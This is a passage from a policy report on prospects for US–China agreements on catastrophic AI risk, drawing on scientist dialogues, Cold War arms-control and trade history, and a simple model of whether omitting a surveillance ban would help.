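Experts' views reach governments most directly through people who advise governments or work for them, and China has several. Yao signed all five statements, and he helps to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Two other leaders of the association, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Yi Zeng, have each signed more than one. Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, in April 2025. That July he warned publicly that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

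The dialogues also give foreign scientists a way to meet Chinese officials. IDAIS arranged such meetings in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. According to the organisers, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but this did not commit them to anything.

American scientists have no comparable route to their government. IDAIS's published lists for its first four meetings identify no one as a serving American official. People have also moved out of government. Tarun Chhabra, for example, led the American delegation in Geneva and later went to work for Anthropic. An American scientist who wants to influence the president now has to persuade company executives or members of Congress first.

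Reports can spread expert agreement further than personal contacts can, because officials can cite a report without having met the scientists. The leading example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026), which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including Yao and Zhang. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

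The experts alone decided what went into the AI report, which makes it more credible as science but less useful in diplomacy, because neither Washington nor Beijing has to accept any of it. In contrast, government delegates to the UN's climate panel approve the summary of each climate report line by line. This is slow and often weakens the wording, but it makes the result harder for their governments to disown.

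Safety institutes, unlike advisers and reports, could test the same model with the same method in both countries. If an American and a Chinese institute both measured how much a model helped a beginner grow a virus and got similar results, negotiators could write a rule around that test. Without an agreed test, a ban on "dangerous" models would leave each government to decide which of its own models were dangerous.

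The groundwork for this is still mostly scientific. Researchers from CAICT and from American laboratories contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, whose topics include assessing the risk of losing control and building secure facilities for testing. A list of research problems is far easier to agree on than a shared limit, but it could help the two governments exchange testing methods, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted in November.

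### The sealed boxes of 1962

Cold War scientists once got an idea from a private meeting into a letter between heads of government. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs, who attended as individuals. At the time, Washington and Moscow could not agree on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on distant instruments, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Moscow regarded inspectors as spies.

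At the Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. The detectors would record tremors without foreigners present and reduce the number of inspections needed. In December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

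The Americans first wanted eight to ten inspections and later seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it needed neither boxes nor inspectors. The scientists had helped narrow the dispute, but the politicians could not settle the rest.

The scientists may have contributed less to even this limited success than it appears. Soviet scientists needed official approval to attend, and Moscow may have used them to float an idea it was already considering. Beijing could be using the Chinese signatories to the IDAIS statements in the same way. If so, their signatures are a hint of what Beijing might tolerate, but they don't commit it to anything.

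The Beijing red lines of 2024 had no such effect. The scientists presented them to Chinese officials in March, two months before the US and China held their first AI talks in Geneva. Those talks ended without a joint statement, and neither government appears to have mentioned the red lines afterwards.

Two months is little time for an idea to get through a bureaucracy, but the main difference was probably that the sealed boxes answered a question the governments were already negotiating. When the scientists presented their red lines, the two governments had not yet held their first talks on AI, so there was no negotiation for the red lines to help. The one limit that Biden and Xi agreed on later that year, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, was not among the five red lines.

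The London statement had a better chance of being useful. It asked the leading AI countries to share information about cyber threats, and five months later Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel. This is only weak evidence that the statement influenced them, because the summer's break-ins by AI agents gave both governments a reason to want a channel anyway.

### What the signatures prove

The five statements are good evidence that scientists from both countries can agree on a text about catastrophic risk that leaves out surveillance, even when the demands are as specific as compulsory DNA screening. Robinson's signature suggests that a career in human rights need not stop someone from accepting a text on other dangers.

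Some of this agreement results from who attended. The organisers choose whom to invite, and scientists who think a joint text must condemn surveillance in Xinjiang are unlikely to come. A professor at a Chinese state university would also take a personal risk by signing such a condemnation. The statements therefore show that Chinese scientists can work on other subjects without a surveillance ban, but not how they would vote on a ban if they were free to choose.

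Agreement among experts does not show that officials would sign the same texts, because officials would face consequences that the experts do not. A scientist can call for an international audit without having to let auditors into a military data centre or explain to voters why a rival caught up. Bengio can ask for a legal compact, but he does not have to find 67 votes for it in the Senate.

The statements still help to answer the report's main question. Both governments have seen texts that contain no ban on surveillance and have not adopted those either, so something other than a surveillance clause must have held them back. The reasons the two governments gave in September 2026 were an American wish to stay ahead and a Chinese suspicion of containment.

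The AI dialogue now gives the scientists a negotiation in which their answers might be wanted, which they lacked in March 2024. Compulsory DNA screening would be a good first test, because the London text already describes it and both governments could accept it without slowing their AI companies. If Bessent or his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, put it on the agenda, that would be better evidence of the scientists' influence than a sixth statement.

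## Have human-rights disputes blocked agreements between rivals before?

Human-rights disputes have helped block a trade agreement, but in the best-known arms talks, the weapons terms explain more of the outcome. In January 1975 the Soviet Union gave up normal trade terms with the United States, partly because Congress had made them conditional on letting Jews emigrate. Yet the two countries signed nuclear treaties in 1979 and 1987 while they were arguing about dissidents. In 1994 Washington stopped tying China's trade status to human rights, but China did not join the World Trade Organization (WTO) until more than seven years later.

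### Emigration and Soviet trade

In 1972 the United States agreed with the Soviet Union to grant Soviet goods "most-favoured-nation" (MFN) status, meaning the ordinary tariffs that a country charges most of its trading partners. The same year, Moscow imposed a heavy exit tax on educated Jews who wanted to leave. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the American trade bill. It denied MFN status and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, unless the president told Congress that he had received assurances of better treatment.

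The White House preferred to raise emigration privately, so Congress linked it to trade. Moscow made concessions at first and stopped collecting its tax on emigrants. In October 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Senator Henry Jackson exchanged letters on how Soviet practice would change, and Jackson presented them as a victory. Within days the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent Kissinger a letter about the deal. Moscow published Gromyko's letter on 18 December.

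The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had breakfast with Kissinger that morning and recorded the conversation in his journal (Dobrynin 1974, *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*). Dobrynin complained about interference in Soviet internal affairs and about a separate bill that capped credits from the Export-Import Bank, a US agency that finances American exports, at $300 million over four years. By his account, Kissinger had not known about the cap and shouted at his deputy over the telephone.

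President Gerald Ford signed the trade bill on 3 January 1975. A week later Moscow refused to put the 1972 agreement into force. According to Kissinger's statement in the *Department of State Bulletin* (1975), Moscow refused because it believed the new law contradicted the unconditional terms of 1972 and violated the principle of non-interference. Moscow also warned that it would publicly deny having given any assurances about emigration.

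The main rival explanation is the credit cap. The political scientist Robert Freedman writes in an encyclopedia article (Freedman, *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*) that Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion in credits and repudiated the agreement after Congress limited them to $300 million. More than 100 Soviet Jews also blamed the cap (JTA, *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due*), though they had an interest in defending the amendment. But FBIS's *Trends in Communist Propaganda* (1975), an American analysis of foreign broadcasts, found that Soviet media complained mainly about the emigration terms and seldom mentioned credits. That is weak evidence of motive, because a government would rather say it refused a deal out of dignity than admit that the loan was too small.

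Kissinger called the cap on credits "an important factor", but he thought Moscow had weighed everything it stood to gain against the intrusion. His reading fits the facts best, because Moscow tolerated quiet bargaining over emigration while it expected large credits and stopped once the bargaining became a public condition and the credits shrank. The emigration dispute was therefore at least a contributing obstacle, though it is unclear whether removing it alone would have saved the agreement.

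Moscow kept the refusal from spreading to arms control. Soviet commentators insisted that they still supported détente, the easing of superpower tensions. Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had agreed on ceilings for long-range nuclear weapons at Vladivostok in November 1974, during the emigration dispute, and their negotiators kept working from those ceilings. In August 1975 both men signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered both European borders and respect for human rights. The Act was not legally binding, and Moscow later jailed Soviet citizens who monitored Soviet compliance. Like the UNESCO wording that China accepted in 2021, it suggests that rivals can agree on a text that combines human rights with other issues when it commits them to little.

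Some historians think the amendment did more lasting damage. Yungblud and Ilyin (2020), in *Jackson–Vanik Amendment and Development of Soviet-American Relations in 1972-1975*, call it the turning point between détente's height and its decline. They add that the Watergate scandal had left the administration too weak to broker a compromise between Moscow and Jackson. *Who Killed Détente?*, an article in *International Security*, puts much of the blame elsewhere, arguing that Washington's refusal to cooperate on an Arab–Israeli settlement contributed to the collapse.

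The pressure may also have helped more Jews leave the Soviet Union. Freedman observes that Jewish emigration soared whenever Moscow wanted trade or other benefits from Washington, as in 1978–79, and reached 213,042 people in 1990. But Congress did not repeal the Jackson–Vanik amendment when Moscow let people go. According to Yungblud and Ilyin, Congress repealed it for Russia only in 2012, and then replaced it with sanctions on Russians accused of human-rights abuses. Governments have less reason to meet a condition if they expect it to remain in place after they comply.

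### Carter, Sakharov and SALT II

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II) were supposed to turn the arms ceilings agreed at Vladivostok into a treaty. Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, wanted deeper cuts and was determined to criticise Soviet abuses openly. On 5 February he wrote to Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and the Soviet Union's best-known dissident. Nine days later he wrote to Brezhnev, suggesting "significant reductions" in nuclear forces and asking whether the two sides could leave cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber until later (Carter, *Letter, President Carter to Secretary Brezhnev*).

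Brezhnev's reply (1977, *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*) is mostly about weapons. He argued that leaving cruise missiles out of an agreement would block one channel of the arms race and open another. He thought deep cuts would favour the United States, which had nuclear-armed allies and bases close to Soviet territory. He turned to human rights only near the end, calling the issue a "pseudo-humane pretence" for interference. He asked how he should treat a president who wrote to him while also writing to a "renegade".

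Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took two proposals to Moscow at the end of March. Washington's preferred proposal would have lowered the ceiling on missile launchers and bombers from the 2,400 agreed at Vladivostok to between 1,800 and 2,000. The other kept the Vladivostok numbers and postponed the dispute over cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber. Brezhnev rejected both and made no counterproposal. In his memoirs, quoted in the State Department's *January–May 1977*, Vance recalled being angered by the "vehemence and finality" of the refusal.

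That vehemence is part of the case for blaming human rights. The Politburo had also approved instructions on 18 February for Dobrynin to raise the subject with Vance. The case for blaming the arms proposals rests on the letter itself and on the memoirs of Carter and Dobrynin. Carter wrote that Brezhnev's "primary objection" was to the deep cuts, although Brezhnev also strongly opposed the human-rights policy. Dobrynin wrote that Carter had pursued drastic reductions and given up a treaty he could have had. Memoirs are self-serving, and Dobrynin may have played down his government's sensitivity about dissidents. But Carter had less to gain from admitting that he had asked for too much.

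Later events are better evidence than either memoir. Soviet courts convicted several prominent dissidents in 1978, and Vance met Gromyko in Geneva that July while one of them, Anatoly Shcharansky, was on trial. The talks continued even though the human-rights dispute had worsened, and Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty set a ceiling of 2,400, falling to 2,250, much closer to Vladivostok than to the American offer of March 1977. A separate protocol restricted cruise missiles, and Brezhnev gave a written assurance about Backfire. Between the refusal and the signing, Washington changed its arms proposal but kept its human-rights policy, so human rights were not a real obstacle to signing, though they may have slowed the talks.

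The treaty then needed Senate approval, and Jackson was again a leading opponent, this time mainly on military grounds. Critics also doubted that Washington could verify the treaty, because it had lost listening posts near Soviet test sites after the Iranian revolution. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. The Senate never voted on the treaty, though both governments broadly observed its limits until 1986. The invasion was an act against another country and did not concern how the Soviet Union treated its own citizens.

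### Reagan's wider agenda

At his summits, President Ronald Reagan insisted on discussing human rights, regional wars and contacts between ordinary people as well as arms. He thought nations were armed "because they distrust each other", according to a speech text held by the Reagan Library. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to limit the talks to arms control. Reagan raised emigration, dissidents and Afghanistan anyway, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

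In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview *Edward L. Rowny*, Reagan's arms adviser remembered little progress on human rights at Reykjavik, but said that only Moscow's linkage of arms cuts to SDI, Reagan's planned missile shield, stood in the way of agreement. So the deal was blocked by a link between two military issues. Moscow kept that link for several more months. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) records that in February 1987 the Soviet chief of staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, told visiting Americans that his government would go ahead only with a "package" covering intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons and missile defence.

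At the end of February 1987, Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the wider arms-control package. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, abolishing a whole class of land-based missiles. In a speech published as the Heritage Foundation's *On the Eve of My Meeting with Gorbachev*, Reagan said the Soviet Union would have to remove almost four times as many deployed warheads as the United States, and he promised inspections at short notice. American inspectors were soon living beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. Ten years earlier, Brezhnev had listed on-site inspection among the demands from Carter that he considered one-sided.

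Reagan never made the INF Treaty depend on human rights. According to *Geneva to Moscow*, a history of the summits, he believed that stark ultimatums to the Soviets would "make it impossible for them to give in". Historians mostly attribute the treaty to factors other than human rights. *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World* (2021) credits the trust that began to grow at Reykjavik. Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 INF Treaty* emphasises Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons, and Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* emphasises pressure from the peace movement. Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending to rebuild the economy.

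However, Gorbachev was relaxing control at home in the same months, and released Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986. Whatever made him willing to free dissidents may also have made him willing to admit foreign inspectors, so the INF Treaty is weaker evidence about a government that does not intend to relax control. SALT II is the better comparison for such a government, but each side checked compliance mainly by satellite. Neither treaty is an example of an unreformed police state opening its military factories to a rival. China went some way toward this in 1997, when it accepted chemical-weapons inspectors without changing its treatment of critics.

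### China's trade status

The Jackson–Vanik amendment also applied to China, so China needed a presidential waiver every year to keep its most-favored-nation (MFN) trade status. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress fought over the renewal every year. Bill Clinton had accused his predecessor of "coddling" Beijing. On 28 May 1993 he renewed the status for a year and listed the human-rights improvements that China would have to show by June 1994, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Confusion in U.S. China Policy*.

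Beijing refused to make concessions under pressure, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher reported that China had made no significant progress on human rights. On 26 May 1994 Clinton renewed China's trade status anyway and announced that he would "delink" it from human rights. He conceded that China still committed "very serious human rights abuses" but said broader strategic interests justified the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Reverses His Policy, Renews China Trade Status* (1994). Those interests included China's veto in the UN Security Council and a Korean peninsula free of nuclear weapons.

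The other explanation is commercial. The Independent reported that American companies exported about $8 billion of goods a year to China and had lobbied hard, though Clinton denied giving in to them. Dole (1994), the Republican leader in the Senate, praised the decision in *Extending MFN to China Is the Right Thing* as critical for wheat growers and the aviation industry. Both explanations could be true, and under either one Washington dropped its condition even though China had not met it.

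Dropping the condition preserved existing trade but did not produce a new agreement. Members of Congress could still try to block each renewal, and Richard Gephardt, the leader of the House Democrats, urged them to do so in a speech (Gephardt, *Rep. Gephardt 5/27 Remarks to Detroit Economic Club*). China had been negotiating to join the world trade system since 1986, and the bargaining over tariffs, farm goods, banking and telecommunications continued. Beijing suspended the talks for several months in 1999 after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. The two governments agreed on terms that November, Congress approved permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the WTO in December 2001.

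The 2000 law set up a commission of legislators and officials to monitor human rights in China, which gave members of Congress who cared about the subject a reason to vote for the trade terms. The commission could criticise Beijing but not revoke the trade terms.

### What four cases can support

Human-rights disputes did the most damage when one government had to publicly change its conduct at home to get something from the other, and much less when leaders raised them alongside a negotiation and let it continue. In both arms cases, the talks stopped and restarted when the terms on weapons changed. In the trade cases, disputes over money and market access were at least as hard to resolve.

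This pattern has a serious weakness because both conditional cases concerned trade and both unconditional ones concerned arms, so the difference could come from the subject rather than the condition. Neither Carter nor Reagan put a human-rights clause in a nuclear treaty, which would be the closest equivalent to putting a surveillance ban in an agreement on catastrophic AI risk.

An arms treaty might survive such a clause better than a trade deal would. After Moscow rejected the trade agreement in 1975, Soviet commentators pointed out that it could buy from West Germany, France, Britain and Japan instead. But only Washington could limit American missiles. An AI agreement would resemble the missile treaties in this respect, because only the United States can restrain American developers. This is an argument about incentives, though, and none of the four cases tested it.

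The selection also favours disputes that became famous. If a government found the other side's repression so intolerable that it never proposed a treaty, there may be no negotiation for historians to study. In three of the cases, an American administration wanted a deal and was prepared to overlook a lot to get it, and Carter wanted SALT II despite his criticisms. An administration that did not want a deal could cite human rights as its reason, and it would be hard to tell whether the objection was sincere.

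The cases show that negotiators cannot always keep human rights separate from other issues. Nixon, Ford and Kissinger all tried to, and Congress overruled them. Today's Congress could do the same to an AI agreement that needed legislation, and a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

### Where AI differs

Governments owned every missile that SALT II and the INF Treaty covered, but private companies develop most advanced AI, so each government would have to bind its own industry before it could promise anything to the other. Companies also lobby, and in 1994 exporters mostly wanted Washington to drop human rights from its dealings with China. AI companies are divided. Nvidia has pressed for permission to sell chips to China, while Anthropic has pressed for tighter controls, citing repression among its reasons.

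AI also changes faster than diplomats have usually worked. SALT II took about six and a half years to negotiate, from November 1972 to June 1979, and cruise missiles, still in development, became one of the hardest disputes. If better methods kept cutting the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year, the requirement would fall by a factor of more than 1,200 over that period, and a cap on computing drafted when the talks opened would be far too loose by the signing.

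Inspection was simpler under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of missile, so a single one found after the deadline would prove a violation. A cap on AI training would leave most chips in legal use, and inspectors would have to tell permitted from forbidden computing on identical hardware. Arms control is rare because inspection can reveal too much, and no inspector has yet used the proposed methods for checking AI in a rival's data centre.

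Another difference is that police forces run surveillance software on the same kinds of chips that an AI agreement might count. An inspector checking a Chinese data centre for secret training could therefore come across a system that tracks Uyghurs, even if the treaty never mentioned surveillance. Soviet negotiators could discuss warheads without exposing the work of the KGB, the secret police, because missiles cannot be used for surveillance.

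## What would change if surveillance were left out?

Leaving surveillance out would change little in a deal between only the United States and China, because the agendas that analysts and officials have suggested for their talks don't include a surveillance ban. It could change more in a treaty open to all countries, because campaigners and democratic governments would help draft it and some of them want a ban. In both cases, the benefit depends on how many other obstacles remain.

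### Level by level

The table lists the obstacles at each level of commitment, for a bilateral deal and then for a many-nation treaty. The last column shows the probable effect of adding a clause against mass surveillance.

| Parties | Level | Other obstacles | Effect of a surveillance clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 1. Statement | Hardly any | None, if the wording is voluntary |
| US and China | 2. Incident channel | Disagreement over what to report, secrecy, calls that nobody answers | Little, unless "incident" includes abuses by the police |
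| US and China | 3. Ban | American dislike of limits and, for some bans, verification | Could block it, but no agenda for the talks contains one |
| US and China | 4. Verified limits | Verification, the race, chip controls, a possible Senate vote | Could block it, but the other obstacles already do |
| Many nations | 1. Statement | Hardly any | None, as with UNESCO's recommendation |
| Many nations | 2. Incident channel | The same as for two countries, plus weak reporting laws | Some, because human-rights abuses may count as incidents |
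| Many nations | 3. Ban | The same as for two countries, plus American opposition to global rules | Could block it, and the draft may well contain one |
| Many nations | 4. Verified limits | The same as for two countries, plus inspections in many more places | Could block it, but the other obstacles already do |

At level 2, surveillance could enter through the definition of an AI incident. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, proposes that officials agree on what counts as an AI risk or incident, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together afterwards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of whose members are rich democracies, counts human-rights violations among the harms that make an event an AI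 incident. Under that definition, a camera system that singled out Uyghurs would qualify. Washington and Beijing could avoid the problem by counting only physical and economic harm.

A surveillance clause could do the most damage to a bilateral ban, because some narrow bans, such as a rule against selling unscreened DNA, face few other obstacles. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the two countries' views on eight types of risk, using 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents collected in April 2024. They found strong overlap on reliability and transparency and moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, which include help with making weapons. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap, which suggests that a surveillance clause would fit badly in such a ban.

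That evidence about surveillance is indirect, because Siddiqui and colleagues define privacy risk as the unauthorised use or sharing of personal information, which excludes surveillance that a state's own law permits. Their American material also relies heavily on an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked.

### A treaty open to all countries

A many-nation treaty would have more people who want a surveillance ban among its drafters than a US–China agreement would. Supporters of red lines often treat surveillance and catastrophic risk together, as the Global Call for AI Red Lines does in its examples. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of 76 experts where participants discussed a ban on using AI to monitor or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful speech.

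Many governments are also more used to writing rules about how AI is used, such as a surveillance ban, than rules about what it can do, such as a ban on models that can design a pathogen. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. It found that prohibitions there cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system is able to do. This figure does not show how many governments would insist on a surveillance ban.

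Even if the first draft included a surveillance ban, negotiators might remove or weaken it before it could block the treaty. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, none of them from continental East Asia. China therefore had no part in those talks, yet the final text contains no surveillance ban. In a wider negotiation, Beijing could probably count on some of the same governments to help weaken a ban.

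A treaty among many nations would also face more obstacles of other kinds. Trump opposes global AI regulation of any kind. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined are legally binding, and outside the EU none of the 20 jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models. They also cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which concluded that meaningful global coordination would be possible only after an AI crisis crossed borders.

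### How much would separating help?

A small model shows how the obstacles combine. Suppose an agreement needs two things: surveillance must not block it, and nothing else must block it. Let *s* be the chance that surveillance does not block it and *Q* the chance that nothing else does. If the two are independent, the chance of an agreement is

*s* × *Q*.

Leaving surveillance out raises *s*, the chance that surveillance doesn't block the deal, from 0.7 to 1. The 0.7 is invented, as are the numbers below.

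| *Q* | Chance of agreement with the clause | Chance without it | Share of failures that surveillance alone would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 30% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 80% | 55% |

Dropping the surveillance clause raises the chance of agreement by the same proportion in every row, about 43 per cent. In percentage points, the gain is (1 − *s*) × *Q*, which is 1.5 when *Q* is 0.05 and 24 when *Q* is 0.8. The last column shows the share of failed negotiations in which surveillance is the only obstacle. That share is more than half when other obstacles are small, but when they are large, almost all failed negotiations would have failed without the clause too.

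Verified limits on AI training probably belong in the top row. A bilateral rule on DNA screening may belong near the bottom, but nobody is likely to attach a surveillance clause to it, so *s* would be close to 1 and leaving surveillance out would again gain little. The clause matters most when an agreement is otherwise within reach and someone insists on including surveillance. A many-nation ban on dangerous uses of AI comes closest to meeting both conditions.

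Nobody has measured *Q*. The closest thing to an estimate is a poll in Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who is now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for the two governments' dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on unofficial dialogues or AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic.

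Kimmel found the participants through personal contacts and referrals, and 13 people are too few to give precise figures. But making progress in a dialogue is easier than reaching a binding agreement, so if the former officials are right, *Q* is below one half for most subjects.

### Leaving out a dispute or settling it

Leaving surveillance out of the agreement would leave the dispute over it unresolved. American sanctions over Xinjiang would remain, as would some senators' objections and the fear of an authoritarian power winning the AI race. If the two governments settled the dispute, these problems might ease and *Q* might rise.

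Suppose settling the surveillance dispute raised *Q* from 0.05 to 0.07. The chance of an agreement would then double from 3.5 to 7 per cent. Dropping the clause would account for the rise from 3.5 to 5 per cent, and the easing of mistrust for the rise from 5 to 7. The two effects are about equal in proportion, since each raises the chance by about 40 per cent. The effect of easing mistrust would be the larger if *Q* rose above about 0.071 (0.05 ÷ 0.7).

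If *Q* starts at 0.8, the indirect effect can't be larger than the effect of dropping the clause, because even raising *Q* to 1 would improve the odds by only 25 per cent, compared with 43 per cent from dropping the clause. The indirect routes may therefore outweigh the clause only while the other obstacles are serious. But settling the dispute would require Beijing to change how it polices its population or Washington to stop objecting, and diplomats who separate the issues are trying to avoid asking for either.

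### When obstacles are linked

Multiplying *s* by *Q* is correct only if the obstacles are independent, and they probably aren't. If surveillance would block 30 of 100 possible negotiations and something else would block 95, leaving surveillance out gains no agreements when all 30 are among the 95, and five when the two groups overlap as little as possible. The model's answer is 1.5. With *Q* at 0.8, the gain would be between 10 and 30 agreements.

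A large overlap between the surveillance dispute and the other obstacles seems likelier. A Chinese government that rejects foreign judgements on its police would probably reject foreign inspectors for similar reasons, and an American senator who distrusts Beijing over Xinjiang probably also expects it to cheat. The model therefore tends to overstate the gain from leaving surveillance out. Whatever the overlap, leaving it out can't add more than five agreements in 100 while other obstacles block 95.

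A more serious weakness is that the model treats *Q* as fixed, although governments reduce the other obstacles partly by talking. It may therefore understate the benefit of leaving surveillance out. A quarrel over surveillance in the first year could end the talks before anyone had worked on verification. If several years of undisturbed work would have raised *Q* from 0.05 to 0.2, a 30 per cent risk of an early breakdown would lower the chance of an agreement by 6 percentage points instead of 1.5. This is a good reason to keep surveillance out even while an ambitious agreement looks remote.

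Unrelated disputes have ended US–China talks, as happened after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but none of the breakdowns Kimmel lists came from China's surveillance of its own people. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the mismatch between the two delegations for the 2024 Geneva talks' drift into political and trade disputes. The record supports keeping unrelated disputes out of AI talks, but the evidence is stronger for chips and Taiwan than for surveillance.

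### Proposals for separate forums

Several analysts have suggested moving disputes to other forums, and most of them mean disputes over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts on a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons. Export controls and any international regulation would go on separate tracks. The dialogue would not be a negotiation, so neither side would adopt a safety test only because the other had promised to. They expect at most mutual understandings like the one on nuclear weapons in 2024, not a treaty. Red lines might follow once the two sides trusted each other more.

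This approach has some support in China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that holding separate meetings on difficult issues such as chips could improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Siddiqui and colleagues would divide the subjects among more forums. The two governments would discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, industry groups would handle the labelling of AI-generated content, and unofficial dialogues would take up newer ideas. They made recommendations only where they found strong or moderate overlap, so they propose no forum for privacy.

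Kimmel would leave export controls in the existing economic channels. The closest subject to surveillance in Kimmel's plan is censorship, on which "the two sides will never agree". Kimmel says Washington should respond to it alone, through countermeasures at home and by promoting American AI abroad. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely soon but hopes that exchanging information about incidents will prepare the way for something more ambitious.

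The advice that deals most directly with human rights dates from April 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks. The Center for a New American Security's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* predicted that Beijing would complain about export controls and that Washington would want to examine the use of AI in Chinese human-rights abuses. It advised the two sides to mention these issues briefly and move on to shared interests, since a working group could solve neither. In Geneva, they got stuck on export controls instead.

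A treaty among many nations could deal with surveillance and extreme risks in separate supplementary treaties, called protocols. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would put rules on extreme risks in a protocol that a core group of countries could adopt first. The group would then try to bring in every other country, so that no one could develop dangerous AI outside the rules. Governments took a similar approach to protecting the ozone layer, adopting a general convention in 1985 and a protocol with binding cuts two years later. A surveillance ban could go into another protocol, which China could decline to join without leaving the convention.

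A more recent plan, proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, would cover only extreme risks. Its Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks would have no central regulator. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), it would set minimum safeguards against two "ultimate dangers", one of which is AI that enables weapons of mass destruction. Its supporters expect common ground to grow out of the rules that countries are already making. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites new laws in Brazil and South Korea and risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates. These are good evidence that governments worry about the same dangers, but much weaker evidence that they would bind themselves to one another, since few of the provisions Schwab and colleagues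 examined are binding even at home.

Most participants at The Future Society's meeting thought a new treaty was the wrong place to start. Several suggested extending the existing treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to AI, partly through court rulings. China and the United States belong to all three, and none of them deals with surveillance, so the subject would not come up. But participants recognised that great-power rivalry makes existing agreements hard to extend.

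### Where surveillance would go

None of these plans gives surveillance an effective forum of its own. UNESCO's text is voluntary, and the United States is leaving the organisation. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against even debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. Washington and Beijing used to discuss such matters in a separate human-rights dialogue, but they do not appear to have met for it since the 19th round in August 2015.

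Leaving surveillance out of an agreement would mean dealing with it through sanctions, national laws and public criticism instead. Rights groups and some democratic governments might refuse to support a catastrophic-risk treaty that omitted it. A treaty among many countries would need their votes and campaigning far more than a US–China deal would.
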